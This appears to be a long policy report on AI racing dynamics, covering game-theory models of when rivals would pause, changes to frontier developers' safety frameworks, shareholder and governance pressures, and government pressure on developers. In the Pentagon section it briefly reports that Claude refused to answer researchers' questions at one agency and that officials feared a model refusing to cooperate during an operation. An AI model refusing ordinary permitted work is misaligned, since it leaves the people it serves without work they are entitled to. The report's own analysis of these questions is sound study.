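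Information about rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to spend less effort on safety. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

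No team in this model can stop, and the race happens only once. Frontier developers release new models every few months and share a market, so losing one round is probably less bad for them than an e of 1 implies. Unlike the teams in the model, they also do not know the odds of disaster. The model is better evidence that safety precautions are a serious disadvantage in a close race than it is for any particular level of risk.

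### When would a rival rather stop?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description, arguing that people overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when the dilemma no longer holds. They modelled two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant tasks. A state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses runs none. There are four possible outcomes, and which one results depends mainly on C. Here C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with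 the value of winning safely, not the cost of halting. The outcome also depends on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of coming first and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

| Outcome | What the players do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, typically when they are closely matched |
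| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure that the other would |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe would be so bad that pausing pays even if the other races |

For two evenly matched players in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the formulas in the paper's appendix put the switch from Preemption to Trust at a C of about 1.6, meaning that a player will join a pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The switch to Safe Harmony, where a player will pause alone, comes at about 8.9. If the uncertainty is twice as great, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither player can count on winning by sprinting.

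Companies would fare worse than states in this model. Because of limited liability, a catastrophe costs shareholders about as much as losing a winner-takes-all race, which corresponds to a C of 0. Evenly matched companies that cared only about money would therefore race. Executives who also care about staying alive might have a much higher C.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 to argue that the states' C is rising, but concern expressed at a summit is weak evidence of how much a government would give up to stop. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

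In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result for companies that can watch each other. In their model of two firms, each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in its profits from a little more development exceeds the added risk of disaster. Above a certain level of technology, each firm prefers to stop if the other does.

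At that level, a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. Competition still does harm before they reach that level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm whose rival was stuck at the start would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, but two firms at the same stage of development might continue to about 3.5, when the risk of disaster per unit of time is nearly twice as high as at 1.9.

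The result depends on rivals finding out quickly that a firm has stopped. If they find out slowly, the firm that stops loses ground while its rival carries on, and the firms may race until disaster is certain. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium also ends in disaster if the firms trust each other too little.

In that paper, a firm that stops can never restart, so stopping loses it more than a real pause would. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, only pacing is stable, meaning that firms hold back to let safety research catch up. In between, the same two firms could end up doing either. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all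 make pacing easier.

Pacing is harder when a company can develop a model in secret for months before releasing it, because the company can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating on a pause more attractive. Internal deployment gives AI companies that opportunity. These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because they concern a different kind of information. Knowing how close a rival is can provoke a sprint, while knowing that a rival has stopped can make it safe to stop.

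People don't always act as the equations predict, and at least one experiment has tested how they behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a risk of private loss that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk led participants to make unsafe choices.

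*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI models play a race game of this kind. Against a safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 points for an unsafe round and 1.0 for a safe one. Against an unsafe opponent, the figures were 2.0 and 0.6, so an unsafe round always earned 1.4 points more. The player who had progressed further by the end also won a prize of 100, which the players split if they were level. The risk in these games falls on the player who takes it, so they are better evidence about the fear of losing than about how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

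### How companies write rivals into their rules

Some developers have added the argument about rivals to their safety frameworks. Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original pledge to pause lasted for more than two years, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

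The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, made the largest delays conditional on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

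The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it promises safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. It recommends that the industry go further and stop even well-funded attackers from stealing or misusing such models.

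In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as long as it needs to match them. If a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

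Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to continue is greatest. "Highly capable" also sets a high bar, since it refers roughly to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that had doubled the pace of AI progress. A model with alarming hacking skills could fall short. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and since April 2026 the policy has stated that it remains free to do so. Its decision to delay pretraining its next Claude model was voluntary in this sense.

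People disagree about how much the rewrite changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by one of its advocates, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on another copy of the post replied that the earlier text clearly read as an unconditional policy, so the move to a conditional one was "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

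Anthropic's other reason for the change, according to GovAI, was that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That is a fair criticism of automatic triggers, but it also means that Anthropic expected the cost of a halt to influence how it read its own tests.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High- or Critical-level system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If two companies applied this last condition honestly, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But each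 company would have to compare its safeguards with a rival's, which it cannot fully see.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one developer applied them. The company says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't set a minimum relative to competitors.

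A conditional promise such as Anthropic's to match careful competitors would support a joint pause in the Trust outcome, where each side will stop if the other does. It has no effect if every company waits for strong evidence about the others before pausing.

### Stopping together

If both developers in the invented example halted, the joint risk would fall from 9.75% to 0 and r would return to 1. Halting would also cost each developer less, because neither would lose customers to the other. If that cost fell from $2 billion to $1 billion, each developer's threshold would be 2%, compared with about 8% for halting alone. This lower threshold is the main attraction of rules that bind everyone.

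In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

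Amodei's second essay sets out what he wants from legislation, and thezvi quotes and disputes much of it. The proposals include independently audited risk reports, model testing, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law. He says no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

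Embedded evaluators could also help with the problem of trust by confirming that a company was not secretly training a model during a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators cannot check a company that refuses to admit them, and one such company may be enough to undermine a pause.

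Another remedy is to set common thresholds, so that every developer must stop at the same warning sign. Rodriguez compares this to a building inspection, in which the builder must prove a tower is sound before adding more floors. An auditor or government body would set and enforce the thresholds. She objects that by the time a model reaches a threshold, it is already dangerous and could be stolen, and that today's tests are not good enough to prove a model is safe. As an alternative, she discusses a speed limit, a slowly rising cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model. Companies could partly escape the cap by finding ways to train better models with less computing power.

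A common waiting period would be simpler. If every developer adopted a wait like Anthropic's 14-day one, each would lose some time but keep its place in the race. A short wait would give testers time to find a deep fault in a model, though it would not fix one.

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay products could look like such an agreement. A government could remove this obstacle by granting a waiver limited to safety, or by imposing the delay itself. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. A waiver that let today's leaders set the pace for everyone would be open to that objection, particularly if newcomers had no say. Any national rule also leaves out foreign developers.

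### Does it help to go first?

A developer that halts alone changes the calculation for the others. In the two-developer example, the first halt removes about half of the joint risk. The second developer can then remove all the remaining risk by halting too, so its r rises to 1 and its threshold returns to 4%. But it could also win the halted company's customers, which raises its own cost of stopping.

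Rivals can also learn from a halt. Staff at one company may have seen test results that others have not, and giving up billions of dollars is better evidence of their alarm than a statement would be. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that models of a certain kind carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that they carry only a 1% risk. Its overall estimate of the risk is 2.8%. It also believes that a competitor would halt in 80% of cases if the models carried the higher risk, and in 10% if they carried the lower. If the competitor halts, the rival should put the chance of the higher risk at about 67%, which raises its overall estimate to 7%, above the 4% threshold.

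All those numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the last two. If companies often halt for publicity, or because a product is late, a halt is weak evidence of danger. An unexplained halt is also harder to interpret than one accompanied by the test results. Even a rival that takes the signal seriously may prefer to let another company take on the disadvantage of stopping first. In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms learn of each other's decisions quickly but not instantly, each would like to stop second.

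### A reason or an excuse?

Mowshowitz doubts that the rival argument explains what the companies do. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company sets an example that market pressure forces others to copy. Mowshowitz replies that a company could set the same example from second place, and that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards more powerful AI. Each company's progress is part of its competitors' reason for not stopping.

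The argument can be both sincere and convenient. One way to test a company's sincerity is to ask whether it would stop if everyone else did. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

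In his second pacing essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing competition from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would still apply if every rival agreed to stop, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

A company's lobbying is another test of whether it continues only because of its rivals. If so, it should welcome rules that bind every company, and Amodei's support for legislation counts in his favour here. The rules he describes would make companies assess and disclose their risks. Mowshowitz complains that these rules are too weak, since a company could produce the reports and tests without having to change what it does.

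## Do investors and owners push against a halt?

The executives who decide whether to halt a model answer to their companies' owners. Owners rarely take part in decisions about a particular model, but they elect directors, supply money and set the price of the shares that executives and staff hold. Their interests can therefore affect the decision even if no investor objects to a halt.

### How owners' interests reach the decision

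Investors mostly value AI companies for their growth. Before Anthropic listed, its expected valuation was $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, or about 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A textbook formula gives a sense of what a halt could do to such a valuation. If a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate, its value is

V = D ÷ (k − g)

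where D is next year's payout, k is the annual return investors demand and g is the growth rate. With invented figures of 10% for k and 6% for g, the company is worth 25 times D. If a halt pushes every payout back six weeks and changes nothing else, the value falls by about 1.1%, or $16 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. But if investors take the halt as a sign that growth will be 5%, the company is worth only 20 times D, and the loss is $300 billion. An executive who watches the share price therefore has more to fear from how investors interpret a halt than from the delay itself.

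Even before it goes public, a developer that halts while raising money must justify the decision to people who can refuse to invest. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the $122 billion it raised in March would last about ten quarters. Even Google, with its advertising profits, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

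AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so a fall in the company's value reduces their wealth. At Anthropic, each of the seven co-founders held about 3.6% of the main class of shares before the listing, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their motive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it, since a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.

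Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company also have a legal duty to serve the company and its stockholders. Courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision, so a board can halt a dangerous model if it can link the halt to the company's long-term value. Its legal position is weaker if it openly sacrifices stockholders' interests for other people. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge rejected an attempt by the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, to protect its public-spirited culture, because they had openly put that culture ahead of stockholder value.

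### What can a public benefit corporation put ahead of profit?

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that Delaware law also requires to pursue a public benefit named in their charters. Directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law does not rank these interests, so a board can give up profit to avoid endangering the public, but it can't ignore stockholders' financial interests altogether.

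This duty does not require a board to halt. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board would be well protected whether it delayed a model for three months after a warning sign or reviewed the same evidence carefully and released the model with extra safeguards.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public can still sue for injuries under other laws, but they can't use this law to make a board put safety first. The investors who can use it seem more likely to complain about lost profit than about safety.

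### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic went public with several classes of share, which thezvi describes from the October filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes |
| N | Google and Amazon, among others | No vote, but becomes Class A when sold |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | One share with 50.1% of ordinary votes |
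| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees, almost entirely in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters only |

Ordinary votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to cast the 50.1%, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders' own Class A shares add about 11%. Anthropic says the founders' special voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own and can't be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders could therefore sell most of their shares and keep control.

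Four founders could defeat a proposal to stop training a dangerous model even if every public investor voted for it. Their voting control protects a decision to halt from a shareholder revolt, but it protects a decision to continue just as well.

The Trust is meant to check both the founders and the investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. The trustees can't order a halt themselves, but they can choose directors who would order one or who would replace a chief executive who refused. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body.

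In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the Trust's design described a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees. The required majority rises over time. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

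The listing appears to have changed who holds that power. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, outside investors can't remove this safeguard by themselves, but the founders and employees can, and they have the most at stake in a decision to stop.

The founders' control will eventually lapse as they leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The board will also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which will make replacing the directors slower.

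Voting control does not remove the other sources of pressure. Anthropic still has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments to pay for, so it may need to sell more shares or borrow, and the founders' votes can't stop buyers from offering a lower price.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety and competition

Anthropic lists its governance structure among the risks to share value that a company must disclose to investors. In a September draft, it says this structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

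In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Safety competes with computing power and expensive researchers for limited funds. New models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue, and Anthropic said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) reports that Anthropic also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures.

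These passages imply that a developer slowing down for safety will fall behind. Anthropic goes further on recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz calls its core business plan. He says the company tells investors it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI models to build their successors. He also reads the filing as Anthropic refusing to limit the pace of frontier development on its own, except by allowing embedded evaluators, and thinks the company understates in it how much it would give up for safety.

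Lawyers write such warnings partly to prevent lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how a company will behave. The warnings may make a halt easier, because investors who bought shares after reading them would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility of one. Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the filing suggested, delaying its next Claude model soon after listing without waiting for rivals to do the same. However, the listing had just brought in plenty of money, so the company had little immediate need to please investors.

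### The failed dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known conflict between an AI company's board and its investors took place at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Sam Altman, the CEO, had helped design this structure to protect the company's work from market incentives. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

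Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many held shares, and OpenAI had been preparing to let staff sell some at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff.

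The episode wasn't a dispute about halting a model. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Money may not have been the staff's main motive either, since many admired Altman and the board had told them little about its reasons.

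Even so, it is relevant to a halt, because the directors had the legal power to act and couldn't make their decision last. Microsoft's offer gave much of OpenAI's staff a way to continue the same work there. If the board had been trying to stop a dangerous model, it might have been left in charge of a company without staff while the dangerous work moved to Microsoft.

When Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there, its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it couldn't. Anthropic's trustees would still face a similar problem if they tried to remove the founders. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees could reverse such a decision by voting.

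### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and staff the rest. The Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

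Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan and announced conditions that go beyond ordinary public benefit law. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can require precautions and stop a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would permit.

On paper, investors therefore have less influence over a halt at OpenAI than the standard balancing rule would give them. But when the structure took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the operating company's board. Directors who spend most of their time on the business may find it hard to set its interests aside when they meet as the nonprofit's board.

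### Disappointed shareholders and a postponed listing

In August 2026, OpenAI announced its partial pause in training at almost the same time as reports that shareholders were unhappy. Jin and Driebusch reported in the *Wall Street Journal* (republished by Mint as *OpenAI's second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*) that OpenAI had told investors its revenue rose 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its losses grew. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled to $11.6 billion in the same period. Some OpenAI shareholders had hoped to see the company catching up.

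That article does not mention the pause, which can't have caused results for a quarter that ended in June. The next day, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business article, covered both stories and noted that OpenAI was slowing down just as commercial pressure was rising. The reports show that the company paused while some shareholders were impatient for growth, but not that any investor objected to the pause or tried to shorten it.

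刘 also quoted internet users who suspected that "paused for safety" might become a standard explanation for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. If the users are right, investor pressure might sometimes lead a company to announce a halt, because a safety pause sounds better to shareholders than a failed model.

Altman has described shareholders as a possible source of pressure. On 11 September he told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because doing so would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that the company had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 29 September he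 made the listing conditional on OpenAI's ability to make "confident safety claims" about its models, and said he did not want to add pressure during that work.

The delay also had commercial causes. In June the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing after SpaceX's shares jumped on their debut and then tumbled. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, or possibly sooner if business improved. She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Altman's announcement ruled out an early listing but hardly changed the expected date.

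OpenAI still faced investor pressure as a private company. The day after Altman's remarks, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors can press a company as hard as public ones, though without a daily share price or public quarterly results. Altman also thought it would be "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long to go public.

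### Could investors prefer caution?

Investors have reasons to want a halt, since they would bear part of the cost of an accident. Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

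That second warning matters most to funds that own shares in many AI companies. In the earlier invented example, halting cost a developer $2 billion, an accident cost it $50 billion, and its halting threshold was 4%. Suppose $1.5 billion of the cost of halting is income that moves to rivals, and the accident would also take $50 billion off the rivals' value. A fund with the same percentage stake in every company loses nothing when customers switch between them. Across all the companies, the halt costs $0.5 billion and the accident $100 billion, so the fund's threshold is 0.5%, and it would want to halt much sooner than the developer's own managers would.

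Directors' duties can also favour caution. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream that killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors for failing to set up any system to monitor food safety. An AI company's board that ignored warning signs could face a similar claim.

Founders with voting control sometimes resist investors who want more caution than they do. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings.

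But these investors were a minority, and most people who buy AI shares are betting on growth. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI's capabilities could outpace safety. Investors can also sell before an accident happens. Above all, they usually see a delay but not the test results that prompted it, so they can't demand caution about a danger they don't know about.

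### What evidence would settle it?

The most direct evidence would be records of what investors said before a decision about whether to halt a model. Lawsuits and government inquiries may make board minutes and messages public. A message in which an investor opposes a delay, or a manager cites a funding round as a reason to release a model, would support the view that owners push against halts. Messages from investors demanding a delay would support the opposite view.

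The timing of halts is easier to observe. If owners discourage halts, developers should halt less often in the months before a share sale than soon after one, given warning signs of similar seriousness. Anthropic's delay soon after its listing fits this pattern, but one case could easily be a coincidence. Its behaviour before and after the listing is a better comparison, because the same founders are in charge and only the shareholders have changed much. But its models are also becoming more dangerous, which could make halts more common whatever investors want.

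Share prices could show whether investors punish halts, but not whether fear of that punishment affects executives' decisions. A single day's movement, such as the rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November 2026, isn't enough evidence. A clearer sign would be a halt that a board or safety committee imposed over the chief executive's objections and that staff and investors then left in place.

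## Do governments press their leading AI companies to keep going?

A government can push an AI developer to keep going in at least five ways. It can publicly urge the company to continue, offer contracts or threaten to withdraw them, pay for data centres and speed up their permits, shield the company from regulation, or use the law to compel it. Contracts and subsidies give a developer more to lose by halting. Protection from regulation leaves rivals free to carry on, so one developer's halt removes less of the danger.

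### Encouragement and deregulation in the United States

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. He released his own strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", that July, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes the three orders he signed with it, which fast-track data centre construction, create a programme to export American AI, and require that any language models federal agencies buy be ideologically neutral.

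The data-centre order also offered large projects loans, grants and tax incentives. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. None of this stops a company from halting a model, and the building subsidies don't depend on the company's training schedule. But they make it cheaper to build more data centres, which companies then need to fill with work.

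Public calls to keep going grew louder in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter". According to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he seemed to mean Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He spoke four days before Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, so he wasn't answering it.

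Trump answered it a day later, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the fears about AI a hoax (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks.

David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, wrote that if a company's unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible", but that the company should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the companies had a selfish reason to slow down, since they could face enormous product-liability claims if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack.

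Sacks thus left each company free to stop but opposed rules that would make its rivals stop too. He suspected the leading companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to keep newcomers out. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent made the same complaint to a House committee and said the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI. Their suspicion is reasonable in general, but refusing such rules leaves a cautious developer to halt alone, losing more and achieving less than if its rivals halted too.

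The administration has also ordered a halt. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. Later that month the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The ban was the clearest use of legal force against a frontier developer in 2026, and it relied on export-control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety.

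### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon put much more pressure on Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to keep terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to press reports in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence.

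Instead, on 3 March he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to exclude Claude from its contracts and from the work its contractors do for it.

Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one of them as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its safety advocacy, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

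The dispute is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a halt, because Anthropic had not stopped or delayed anything. It was willing to sell Claude, and the department wanted to use an existing model for more purposes. No one asked the company to train a new model faster or to release one that it thought unsafe.

But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to some halts. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the law the court relied on covers the possibility that a supplier will "deny, disrupt, or limit" functions the government thinks necessary, even without hostile intent. The department showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s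 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

If a developer withdrew a model from military use after a warning sign, it would leave the same kind of gap, and officials could cite the ruling to exclude the developer. Postponing a model that the military doesn't yet have would leave no such gap. If the ruling stands, developers will therefore face this pressure mainly when they consider recalling a model.

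Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, whose maximum value was about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It also loses revenue from contractors who drop Claude, but its total revenue still rose steeply after March. A smaller developer, or one with more government work, would have found it harder to refuse.

### What China and Europe ask of their developers

Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attack. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, accused him of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Alberto also writes that President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", though it is unclear whether Xi used the phrase himself. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted both cooperation on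 safety and tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The Chinese state asks its companies mainly to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Developers must also satisfy the censors. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. Those rules do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, so they can delay a release but not a training run.

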